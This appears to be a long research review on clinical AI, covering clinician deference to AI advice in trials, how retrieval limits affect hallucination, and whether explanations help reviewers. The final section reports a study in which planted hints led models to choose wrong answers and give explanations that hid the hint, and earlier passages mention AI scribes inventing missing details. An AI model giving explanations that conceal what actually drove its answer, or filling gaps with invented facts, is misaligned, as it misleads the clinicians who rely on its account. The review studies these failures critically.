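Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts from the trial. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. Since most of the alerts were sound, most of the unjustified responses were probably failures to act on good advice.

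Penda had to persuade clinicians to use the tool. During the first month of Korom and colleagues' study, clinicians who saw the red alerts left nearly as many problems unresolved as colleagues for whom the software ran silently. After Penda coached the clinicians and showed each of them how they ranked against their peers, the number of unresolved alerts fell substantially.

This was probably good for patients, given how many of the alerts were sound. But a clinician whose manager ranks her by how many alerts she leaves unresolved has a reason to follow the software even when she disagrees with it. On the trial's figures, she should reject about four in every hundred red alerts, and the ranking would penalise her for doing so.

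### When the advice is deliberately wrong

Records of ordinary care rarely show what a clinician would have done without the advice. Experimenters can find out by giving some participants wrong advice on purpose.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known experiment, which predates most work on LLMs. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so experience reduced the drop but didn't prevent it.

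The drops would probably be smaller in a real clinic, because the fake system was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than the systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

A randomised trial with LLM advice had a similar result, though Sánchez doesn't report the size of the effect. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Some could consult ordinary LLM suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious errors in three of six written cases. The physicians who received the errors reasoned less accurately. The course didn't fully protect them, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

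The main problem may be that doctors defer to advice in general, rather than to machines in particular. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Following good advice usually works, which may be why a doctor would accept a mistaken opinion from an AI as well as from a senior colleague.

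The most informative experiment on everyday diagnosis is reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI copilot listened to every consultation and suggested possible diagnoses as the conversation went on, but in the control consultations the doctors couldn't see its suggestions. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without having seen its suggestions.

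When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) where they couldn't. Automation bias therefore can't explain all of the agreement. These were difficult cases, and the same misleading symptoms often led doctors and software to the same wrong diagnosis.

The study's counts also allow a comparison with the consultations in which the AI was right.

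| The AI's suggestion | Doctors who couldn't see it gave the same diagnosis | Doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64% | 82% | 18 percentage points |
| Wrong | 40% | 57% | 17 percentage points |

If the doctors had filtered the advice well, the difference would be large in the top row and close to zero in the bottom one. Instead, the suggestions seem to have influenced them about equally in both cases. They benefited overall because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. With so few consultations, the difference in the bottom row could be due to chance, so the result is tentative and justifies a larger study.

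The doctors' list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the AI copilot and 62.3% without it. But the researchers didn't let the doctors use any other reference, such as a guideline or a search engine, and the difference might have been smaller if they had. At least one author works for Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

The AI helped most with the hardest cases. In the easiest quarter of cases, doctors did about 8 percentage points worse with it, perhaps because they would mostly have been right without it and its suggestions gave them more chances to make a mistake. This analysis was exploratory, so the findings may not replicate.

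The Kenyan figures have no comparison group, so they don't show how many of the 67 clinicians who seemed to adopt harmful advice would have made the same decision alone. In the Spanish copilot simulation, many clinicians who followed harmful advice would have made the same decision without it.

AI advice should be useful for rare diseases, because most doctors have seen few cases of them. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave each of 28 physicians in Chengdu, China, five cases of rare blood diseases. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and answered again. Blood specialists gained little, but the other doctors improved so much that their scores no longer differed significantly from the specialists'.

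When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, the physicians' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse. Yu and colleagues conclude that such lists may mislead clinicians. But their analysis groups answers that got worse with answers that didn't change, and such a list could hardly have improved anyone's answer. The physicians rated the faulty lists as less useful, but only after the researchers had revealed the correct diagnosis. The study is better evidence that doctors can use good advice than that bad advice misleads them.

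### What it costs to check a diagnosis

If doctors could recognise which advice was right, a doctor with a good model should do at least as well as the model alone. But Sánchez reports that in a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on complex written cases when they could use GPT-4 and 74% when they couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Sánchez suggests that the physicians in Goh and colleagues' study gained so little because an LLM's diagnosis takes so much work to check. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can look at the spot again in seconds. AI support has improved screening in large trials, and in a Swedish one, cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. When an LLM proposes a diagnosis, checking it takes a doctor much the same reasoning as reaching one herself. She then has little basis for accepting the LLM's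 answer when it differs from hers. Sánchez calls this explanation a hypothesis, since Goh and colleagues didn't test it.

A visit note is closer to the mammogram, because the doctor can compare a sentence with what the patient said. Some errors in AI advice are just as easy to catch. In Kenya, GPT-4o read the abbreviation "FGC" as female genital circumcision, when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A clinician who works there would dismiss both without looking anything up.

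To catch other mistakes, the clinician has to think of something that isn't on the screen. A 28-year-old woman came to a Penda clinic with pain in the lower right of her abdomen, and the AI's advice didn't mention a pregnancy test. Such pain can come from a pregnancy outside the womb, which can be fatal. The clinician would have had to think of that possibility herself to notice the omission, and she would then hardly have needed the advice.

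Clinicians don't seem to spend much time checking the AI's advice. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the AI. In the Spanish simulation, the copilot added about 35 seconds, which is enough time to read a suggestion and perhaps ask one more question, but not to work through the case again.

Clinicians may also check less carefully when the software raises no concern. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British mammogram readers examined scans with and without AI prompts. Among cancers the AI missed, the median share they detected fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The researchers included unusually many AI errors in the test, so the real effect is probably smaller. A green tick from AI Consult could similarly lead a clinician to skip a question they were about to ask.

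### Who should go first?

Sánchez, like many others, recommends that clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's, which makes sense. A doctor who has written down "reflux" and then reads "drug side effect" knows there is a disagreement to resolve. If she sees the AI's answer first, she may never find out that she would have thought of something else. That may have happened to the clinicians whose replies to patients stayed close to GPT-4's drafts.

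However, a doctor who settles on an answer before seeing the AI's advice may defend that answer. Goh and colleagues suggested that some physicians in their study dismissed correct advice because it contradicted their first impression. The Kenyan clinicians also wrote up their patients before pressing the button for AI advice, and in 362 encounters they stuck with risky plans despite helpful advice. Writing first didn't reliably protect them from harmful advice either.

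Clinicians who decide before seeing an AI's feedback don't always stick to their decision. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan before they saw an LLM's feedback, then changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. How often clinicians change their minds must therefore depend on more than whether they decide first, perhaps on how the feedback looks or how much they trust it.

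The timing of the check within the visit also matters. Penda first considered running AI Consult when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan, and retracting it in front of the patient was awkward. Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the record. This seems a sensible compromise, because the clinician has formed a view by then but may not have shared it yet.

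None of these studies compared the two orders directly. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning clinicians to see the AI's answer before or after writing their own, with some wrong answers mixed in. They would have to count both the wrong advice that clinicians rejected and the right advice that they accepted, because a clinician who never changed her mind would score perfectly on the first count without benefiting from the AI.

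### Holding advice until a physician has seen it

In the Kenyan and Spanish studies, the AI advised a clinician who was already talking to the patient. If the AI talks to the patient itself, someone has to decide when a physician steps in. Google has tried two arrangements for this with AMIE, its conversational diagnostic system.

Sivanathan and colleagues describe a 2026 clinic study in which 100 urgent care patients used AMIE some days before their appointments. A physician watched every chat and could stop any of them. AMIE produced possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a clinician, so any treatment still had to wait for the appointment. Supervising every chat this way would save little of the physician's time.

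Google's 2025 work on physician oversight used a version called G-AMIE, which interviews the patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan but doesn't give the patient individual advice until a physician has reviewed the draft. In a test with simulated patients, G-AMIE identified the most appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in most cases, according to Agweyu and colleagues. The physician can review the case later, in less time than the interview would take.

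This arrangement prevents the patient from acting on advice that no clinician has seen. It can't make the physician better at spotting mistakes, and it may make them harder to spot because she hasn't questioned the patient herself. In the case of the woman whose headache began as she lifted a suitcase, the system might never ask how quickly the pain came on. The physician would then have to notice that the answer was missing from an otherwise tidy summary. If she did, she could have someone ask the woman before any advice went out.

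## Do limits on retrieval and context reduce hallucination?

Limits on retrieval and context can greatly reduce hallucination when the answer is in a source the system can find. In one 2026 comparison, giving five models access to the right guideline cut the share of answers with a hallucination from 42% to 4%. In other tests, retrieval had no effect or made results worse, often because the system fetched the wrong text and the model used it. Tight limits also cause omissions, which are usually less serious for a scribe than for a diagnostic system.

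A model's context is everything it receives for one request, such as the transcript, extracts from the patient's record, retrieved documents and instructions. Developers can restrict which sources the system searches, for example to one guideline or one patient's record. They can also restrict how much material enters the context, for example to the five best passages. Either limit can apply without the other, so a system might search a large library but add only a few passages to the context, or search a single record and include all of it.

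### From question to answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents for each request and has the model answer from them. Most studies grade only the final answer, so they can't show which step went wrong. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), Kim, Sohn and colleagues had 18 medical experts grade the intermediate steps too. The study tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, on 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

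Before anyone asks a question, the developers choose the documents, cut them into passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The system then works through these steps:

1. Query. The system converts the question into the same kind of numbers. A long case description is harder to match than a short question, because it mixes the main problem with age, history and incidental symptoms.
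2. Search. The system picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Kim and colleagues' system fetched 16 passages per question, and only 22% of them were relevant. For 31% of the questions, none were.
3. Selection. The model works out which passages to use. GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant passages per question on average, out of about 3.5 available, and 2.6 irrelevant ones.
4. Answer. The model writes a reply from the passages and whatever it learned in training.
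5. Refusal. If the search finds nothing relevant, the system should say so and stop. The standard set-up doesn't include this step, so the model normally answers anyway.

With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers without factual errors fell from 68% to about 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to about 38.5%. GPT-4o's drop is only about 12 answers out of 200, so some of it could be chance, but neither model showed the improvement that retrieval is supposed to bring.

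Irrelevant passages reduced accuracy more for Llama, the smaller model, than for GPT-4o. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 93.8% of its statements were correct, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. GPT-4o's figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. About 3% of GPT-4o's statements were therefore wrong even when it cited a relevant passage, and no limit on the sources would have prevented those errors.

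### With and without retrieval

The 42% and 4% come from Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. They asked five models 50 questions about mouth cancer, with and without the five best passages from the German guideline on the disease. With the passages, hallucinations were much rarer in every model, including GPT-5, whose rate fell from 28% to 4%. On 25 further questions, the average rate fell from 32% to 1%.

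This system succeeded where Kim and colleagues' failed, probably because its search was much easier. The researchers had written the questions from the guideline, so it always contained the answer, and the five retrieved passages included the right section 92% of the time. Kim and colleagues' system had to search research abstracts, textbooks, guidelines and Wikipedia. When Vollmer and colleagues gave one model, DeepSeek, the correct section directly, its hallucination rate fell to zero.

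The exact rates may not be reliable. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the answers without being told which ones had used the guideline. In an earlier round, human experts found hallucinations in 1.3% of the answers that a model called Mistral gave without the guideline, while the AI judge later put Mistral's rate at 36%. The experts and the judge evidently used different standards. But the judge applied the same standard with and without retrieval, so the size of the drop is more reliable than the starting rate.

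Human experts may not be better judges than the AI, because they could tell which answers had used the guideline 98.5% of the time, even after the researchers removed the citations. An expert who expects retrieval to help may mark those answers more generously. The AI judge may share that bias, since Vollmer and colleagues checked its scores against those of the same experts.

Retrieval also shortened the answers from 484 words to 264, and longer answers were more likely to contain a hallucination. Retrieval still reduced hallucinations after the researchers adjusted for length, so the shorter answers don't fully explain the reduction.

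Other studies measure accuracy, which is related to hallucination but differs from it because a model can pick the wrong answer without inventing anything. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* tested 25 models on 104 questions in 2025. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* tested Gemini 2.5 on 488 questions.

| Comparison | Measure | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
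|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues, five models | Answers with a hallucination | 42% | 4% |
| Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o | Answers free of factual errors | 68% | 62% |
| Radiology questions, 25 models | Correct answers | 67% | 75% |
| Swedish medical questions, Gemini 2.5 | Correct answers | 52% | 66% |

The Swedish researchers warn that they knew the questions and could choose documents that answered them. In the radiology study, a radiologist judged the retrieved text fully relevant for only 48 of the 104 questions, and accuracy on those rose from 68% to 81%. Judging from the averages, accuracy on the other 56 rose from about 66% to 70%, so imperfect retrieval still helped a little.

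Results also differ between models that receive the same documents. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* cites a study by Wada and colleagues in which retrieval eliminated hallucinations from answers about the contrast agents used in medical imaging. It also cites a study by Rewthamrongsris and colleagues, on antibiotics to prevent a heart infection, in which retrieval made two of three models less accurate. In *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation* (2026), where models wrote artificial cancer records in a fixed format, retrieval helped one model, made no measurable difference to a second and severely degraded the third's output. A hospital that changes the model behind its tool should therefore test retrieval again with the new model.

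### Choosing what the system may search

The simplest restriction is a list of approved websites. Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, put 130 neurology questions to three versions of the AI search tool Perplexity in March 2025. Each version searched first the open web, then only the websites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists who didn't know which search had produced an answer rated correct answers as follows:

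| Version | Open web | Approved sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

The weakest version gained most from the restriction. Its odds of a better rating halved when it cited at least one non-professional source, such as a blog or news site, while the strongest version's ratings did not clearly depend on its sources. In the two stronger versions, the restriction mostly turned inaccurate answers into correct ones and hardly changed the share that were plainly wrong.

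But the questions came from the Academy's own guidelines, so the restriction practically pointed the software to the right source. A doctor seeing a patient may not know which society's guideline covers the problem, or whether one does. If the document that answers the question isn't on the approved list, the system can't find it, and without a refusal step it will probably answer from the closest document it has.

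Approved documents also go out of date. Vollmer and colleagues used a guideline from March 2021 and took their correct answers from it. If the best treatment for a given patient had changed since then, a model that repeated the old advice would still have been marked correct. Retrieval makes old advice easier to replace, because a hospital can swap a document without retraining the model, but someone has to keep the documents current.

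A system that searches patient records can also retrieve the wrong patient's records. In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a model other patients' reports. For each of 100 chest X-rays, their system found the three most similar X-rays from other people and gave the model those reports as examples. Giving a model examples like this is a common way to help a general model write in the style of a specialist.

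With retrieval, a combined score for finding the right conditions without adding wrong ones doubled from 0.20 to 0.40, but the share of reports with at least one unsupported finding rose from 32% to 80%. In 95% of the reports, the model copied at least eight consecutive words from another patient's report when those words weren't in the patient's real report. The copied details included a goitre, a catheter and the statement "right breast is absent".

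The search failed most predictably for healthy patients. For 24 of the 28 X-rays without any of the conditions the researchers tracked, it retrieved at least one abnormal report. The software counted X-rays as similar even when they looked alike because the patients had similar builds or the technicians had positioned them the same way.

Unsupported findings were about as common in the most similar quarter of cases (84%) as in the least similar (80%), so accepting only very similar X-rays would do little to reduce them. Idoko and colleagues had more success in a simulation that kept only reports whose diagnoses overlapped with the patient's. This removed 61% of the unsupported findings from the retrieved reports without losing any of the useful ones, but it required already knowing the patient's diagnoses, which the report is supposed to establish.

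The model was an old, general-purpose one that missed most findings with or without help, so a specialist system would probably copy less. It is safer to use access permissions to limit the system's search to the current patient's record, because an instruction to ignore other patients would still leave their details in the context.

### Choosing how much the model reads

Giving a model fewer passages reduces distractions but raises the chance of leaving out the one that matters. In Kim and colleagues' test, the top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 63% of the patients' questions and 82% of the exam-style ones, so a system that supplied only that passage would usually have given the model nothing useful.

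Giving the model more passages didn't reliably help either. On one set of exam questions, Llama answered 67.2% correctly without retrieval and 63.6% with 32 passages. Kim and colleagues then added a filter, trained on the experts' judgements, to remove irrelevant passages, and a second search that used the model's first answer as the query. With both steps and the same starting number of passages, Llama's accuracy rose to 74.0%. GPT-4o improved on the two hardest sets of questions but not on the three where it already did well.

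Which passages the filter keeps therefore seems to matter more than how many it keeps. Searching with the model's first answer is risky, though. If the model first attributes a patient's cough to reflux, the system will search for passages about reflux, and the doctor may then see a wrong diagnosis with good references.

Earlier conversation also takes up context. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in clinical practice*, asked a system based on GPT-5 mini the same question about blood-thinning drugs after heart bypass surgery 100 times. When the question came first, 5% of the answers contained a hallucination. After ten exchanges on related topics, 40% did, and the rate stayed between 37% and 44% as the conversation grew to 50 exchanges.

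The system searched the guideline using the conversation history as well as the new question. In one example, the search without any history found the recommendation for bypass patients. After ten exchanges, it returned advice for patients who had received a stent rather than a bypass and who also needed anticoagulants.

The 100 repetitions used one question and one invented conversation, so they measure how much the answers vary, not how often conversations go wrong. The automated judge also checked each answer against the passages the system had retrieved, so a medically correct statement could count as a hallucination if the search missed the right passage. Forty per cent is probably too high by the definition used for scribes and triage tools above, but retrieving the wrong passage is a problem whatever the rate.

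Jung and colleagues recommend searching with only the latest question. That would work for a complete question like theirs, but not for "and how long should she take it?", which makes no sense without the conversation. A system could rewrite such a question in full before searching, but that step can also go wrong.

### Checking answers against heart guidelines

Retrieval can also come after the model has written its answer. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1 mini, split each answer into single claims. For each claim about the guidelines, the system fetched five passages, and GPT-4.1 mini marked the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. "Unverifiable" is a form of refusal, used when the passages don't contain enough to judge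 the claim. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, up to three times.

Masimov and colleagues ran the experiment three times with each of four search methods, producing 1,920 final answers. They checked all 606 claims refuted on the first pass, whereas in most evaluations of such systems, researchers assume that a refuted claim is a hallucination. A practising internist confirmed the claims that the team classed as hallucinations.

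| What the refuted claim turned out to be | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A true hallucination, which contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| A verifier error, since the claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% |
| Based on a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

More than half of the alarms were therefore false. The real hallucinations were mostly nearly correct. Of 59 distinct hallucinations, 25 gave a wrong number, such as a threshold or dose, and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, such as by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six cited a part of the guideline for something it didn't contain.

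The verifier errors show that a system can have the correct source and still get the answer wrong by misreading it. Masimov and colleagues got better results when they gave the same passages to the stronger GPT-5.4, but it also refuted 113 of the 235 correct claims and declined to judge another 50.

False alarms can introduce errors because the system rewrites correct claims in response. The verifier mistakenly refuted 75 distinct claims, and 15 of them became wrong when GPT-5.4 rewrote them. Of the claims that the verifier still rejected in the final answers, 49 were real errors, and rewriting had introduced 17 of those.

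Masimov and colleagues are too generous in concluding that their system reduces hallucinated content roughly tenfold. They report that 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error, but this counts only errors in claims that the verifier was still rejecting at the end. When the internist reviewed 100 claims that the verifier had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, five were wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 out of 14,274.

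On those figures, the first pass caught 284 hallucinations and missed around 452 errors, so it caught about 39%:

284 ÷ (284 + 452) ≈ 0.39.

The estimate of missed errors is uncertain, with a plausible range of 23% to 75%. Still, if each of the 452 errors were in a different answer, nearly a quarter of the answers would contain one, far more than 1.7%. The five mistakes the internist found were small deviations, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and no accepted claim in the sample was completely invented.

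The study also tested limits on the search. With large passages and no restriction, 44.7% of the alarms were true hallucinations, and the system caught 42 of the 59 distinct ones. With smaller passages from only the correct section of the correct guideline, 50.6% of the alarms were true hallucinations, and the system caught 47. Restricting the search to the correct guideline, but not the section, hardly helped. The narrowest search worked best, but the researchers knew the correct section because they had written the questions from it. GPT-5.4 wrote every first answer without retrieval, so the study can't show whether access to the guideline would have reduced its mistakes.

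### When a model reads AI-written notes

AI tools now write parts of patients' own records, which otherwise seem the safest source. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when another model reads the AI-written parts. They had models use the records of 300 hospital admissions from before LLMs existed to write a discharge summary for each.

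The first experiment added AI-written summaries of earlier notes to the records until these made up between 5% and 50% of the text. Comparison records received the same amount of either text copied from the patient's earlier notes or standard boilerplate, and neither made much difference. When AI summaries made up half of the record, the final summary was rated 0.47 points less accurate on a five-point scale than when copied text did.

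So length alone wasn't the problem, at least in records that started at no more than about 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words). Nor was the AI's wording, because copied notes that an AI had rephrased were about as harmless as the originals. The summaries seem to have changed what the reading model treated as important. It wrote longer discharge summaries with more claims that the doctor's own summary didn't include, but almost no more that contradicted it, so padding may account for much of the lost quality. The effect was modest, about half the normal variation between two attempts at the same summary.

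The second experiment is more worrying. Liu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who, only because the patient keeps asking, writes that a cancer is unlikely to have come back. An AI tool may record this as a possibility the doctor is actively considering. To imitate such overstatements, the researchers inserted an unconfirmed diagnosis, worded as a possibility, into one passage of a record and checked whether it reappeared in the discharge summary.

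The main model repeated the false lead in 24.6% of cases when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The models almost always kept the word "possible" or something like it, so they weren't inventing anything. The two models that summarized the original records most accurately repeated the most false leads, perhaps because more thorough summaries include more of what the record contains. Ordinary quality scores barely changed.

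A doctor on the research team reviewed 24 of the inserted diagnoses and considered 14 overstatements and most of the others reasonable for the patient. Seven of the 14 had reappeared in the summary, and he judged five of those likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Because the researchers chose the sample so that half of the diagnoses had reappeared, seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often overstatements usually reappear.

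These models only wrote summaries, but a diagnostic system that reads the same record would start with the same false lead. Limiting the system to the patient's record would not prevent this. It would help more if the record marked which passages an AI had drafted and the system could look up the doctor's original wording.

### The cough again, with and without the record

In a variation on the case of the 58-year-old man with the dry cough, when the doctor asks about allergies, he says "it's all on the computer", and they move on. His record contains a penicillin allergy, a seven-year-old note about possible asthma that a later test ruled out, and the heart clinic's letter starting him on an ACE inhibitor.

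| | Transcript only | Transcript and full record |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe | Can't add the old asthma, but can't fill in the allergy | Can fill in the allergy, but may list asthma as a current condition |
| Diagnostic system | Suggests reflux, because nobody mentioned the new drug | Can connect the drug with the cough, but may follow the asthma lead |

Limiting the scribe to the transcript is reasonable because its job is to record this visit, and an asthma diagnosis that nobody discussed doesn't belong in the note. The missing allergy does little harm if the scribe writes "allergies not discussed, see record", because the next doctor then knows to look, but it does harm if the scribe writes "no known allergies" to complete the section. Fox and colleagues' scribes, which had no access to records, sometimes made up missing details, so a developer who narrows the context also has to make sure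 the draft shows what is missing.

A sensible compromise would be to give the scribe the transcript and the current allergy and medication lists, and have it label anything it takes from the lists. The doctor could then see that a penicillin allergy, for example, came from the record and not from the conversation. Years of old notes would mostly add material that doesn't belong in today's note.

The same restriction is dangerous for the diagnostic system, which probably won't flag a missing medication list, since models rarely detect when a history is too sparse. The system should be able to search the patient's whole record, including letters from other clinics, because nobody knows beforehand where the deciding fact is. How much of the record an AI system should have access to has also been debated in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals.

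The system could search the entire record for new drugs, recent test results and earlier episodes of cough, but give the model only those extracts, with their dates. The date on the asthma note would at least be a reason to check whether asthma was later confirmed, although the system would still need the later test result to know that it was ruled out.

A narrow context also makes sense for reasoning once the doctor suspects the ACE inhibitor and asks what to prescribe instead. The answer should be in the current blood-pressure guideline, so the system needs only that and the few facts about the patient that affect the choice, such as his kidney function and other medicines.

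## Do explanations and links to sources help reviewers catch errors?

Links to sources probably help if the reviewer opens them and the source supports the statement. A model's account of its own reasoning is less dependable. In one good experiment, such accounts improved radiologists' accuracy but didn't clearly make them better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. A stated confidence level is the least useful because a reviewer can't check it against a single case.

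People call reasons, source links and confidence scores "explanations", but each gives the reviewer something different to check. Suppose a diagnostic system suggests reflux for a man with a dry cough. It might give a reason, such as that his cough gets worse when he lies down. The doctor can check whether this is true of him and whether it points to reflux, but not whether the model relied on it. The system might also link to the line of the transcript where he mentions lying down. This link, a form of provenance, lets her confirm that he said it, but not that reflux is the cause. Or the system might display "85% confident". She can't check that figure against one patient, because it is meaningful only if about 85 of every 100 suggestions with that label turn out to be right.

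### Radiologists who could see the reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz, using a short description and one or two scans. One group had no AI advice, and the other three saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, with its mistakes left in. Of those three, one group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, and one saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

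| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation that came with the diagnosis was right. Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly larger than chance would produce.

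Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last row supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

Part of the reasoning group's advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 got one more case in 20 right when it had to reason step by step. The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways, with conflicting results. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was right, the reasoning group still did best. When they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning made no significant difference. The second analysis excluded many of the cases where the format could have mattered.

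The radiologists may not have checked the reasoning closely. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning, they agreed with it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was also right. Perhaps they recognised the diagnosis from the scan and ignored the reasoning.

The result for the list is more worrying, because many diagnostic systems offer lists. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. But the first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases, while the diagnosis with reasoning was wrong in four, so the groups faced different errors. Spitzer and colleagues also don't report how often radiologists without AI made the same mistakes as GPT-4, which mattered a lot in the Spanish copilot simulation.

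### Trusting an answer because it comes with reasons

Explanations can also make people accept wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Each answer came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made participants more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

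Participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and better models will presumably do so less often.

These participants were not clinicians, and someone with no knowledge of the subject can mostly judge only whether an explanation sounds good. A radiologist can check a statement about a lesion against the scan. If that explains why the radiologists did better, doctors working outside their own field, who probably want explanations most, will be least able to rely on them.

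Studies of clinicians have had mixed results. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, say that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally raise trust in wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions two in which clinicians relied on the AI just as much as before, despite added explanations or better integration into their work.

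Some explanation formats may work better because they make the reader compare alternatives. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found mixed results for the common method of highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the software, and better results when clinicians saw similar past cases or evidence for and against a diagnosis. But the two studies it cites on reducing automation bias this way had only 10 and 16 participants.

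### Is the stated reason the real one?

A model's explanation is "faithful" if it gives the reasons that actually produced the answer. Researchers usually test this by changing part of the question and asking again.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to give up to five reasons for its answer and quote the part of the question each reason was based on. The researchers then blanked out the quoted passages one at a time, which changed the answer only about 10% of the time. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), this is consistent with models making up reasons after choosing an answer.

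The test can't establish this, though it may be true, because exam questions contain overlapping clues. A doctor who recognises appendicitis from five signs would often make the same diagnosis without one of them, even though all five influenced her. Deletions lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points. Afolabi and colleagues say that deletions helped more often than they harmed, but they calculated the share of helpful deletions from the 8 to 14 questions that each model first got wrong, and the share of harmful ones from the 86 to 92 it got right.

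Their test with misleading hints is more convincing. They added a line to each question stating that one of the wrong options was correct, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two models almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that left out the hint would have seen medical reasons for an answer that the model had apparently taken from the hint.

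If a referrer writes "probably reflux" in a letter, a diagnostic system might similarly repeat that guess and support it with textbook reasons. The reviewing doctor might then mistake the letter and the system's answer for two independent opinions. Real letters are less blunt than "the correct answer is option B", so they would probably influence the system less.

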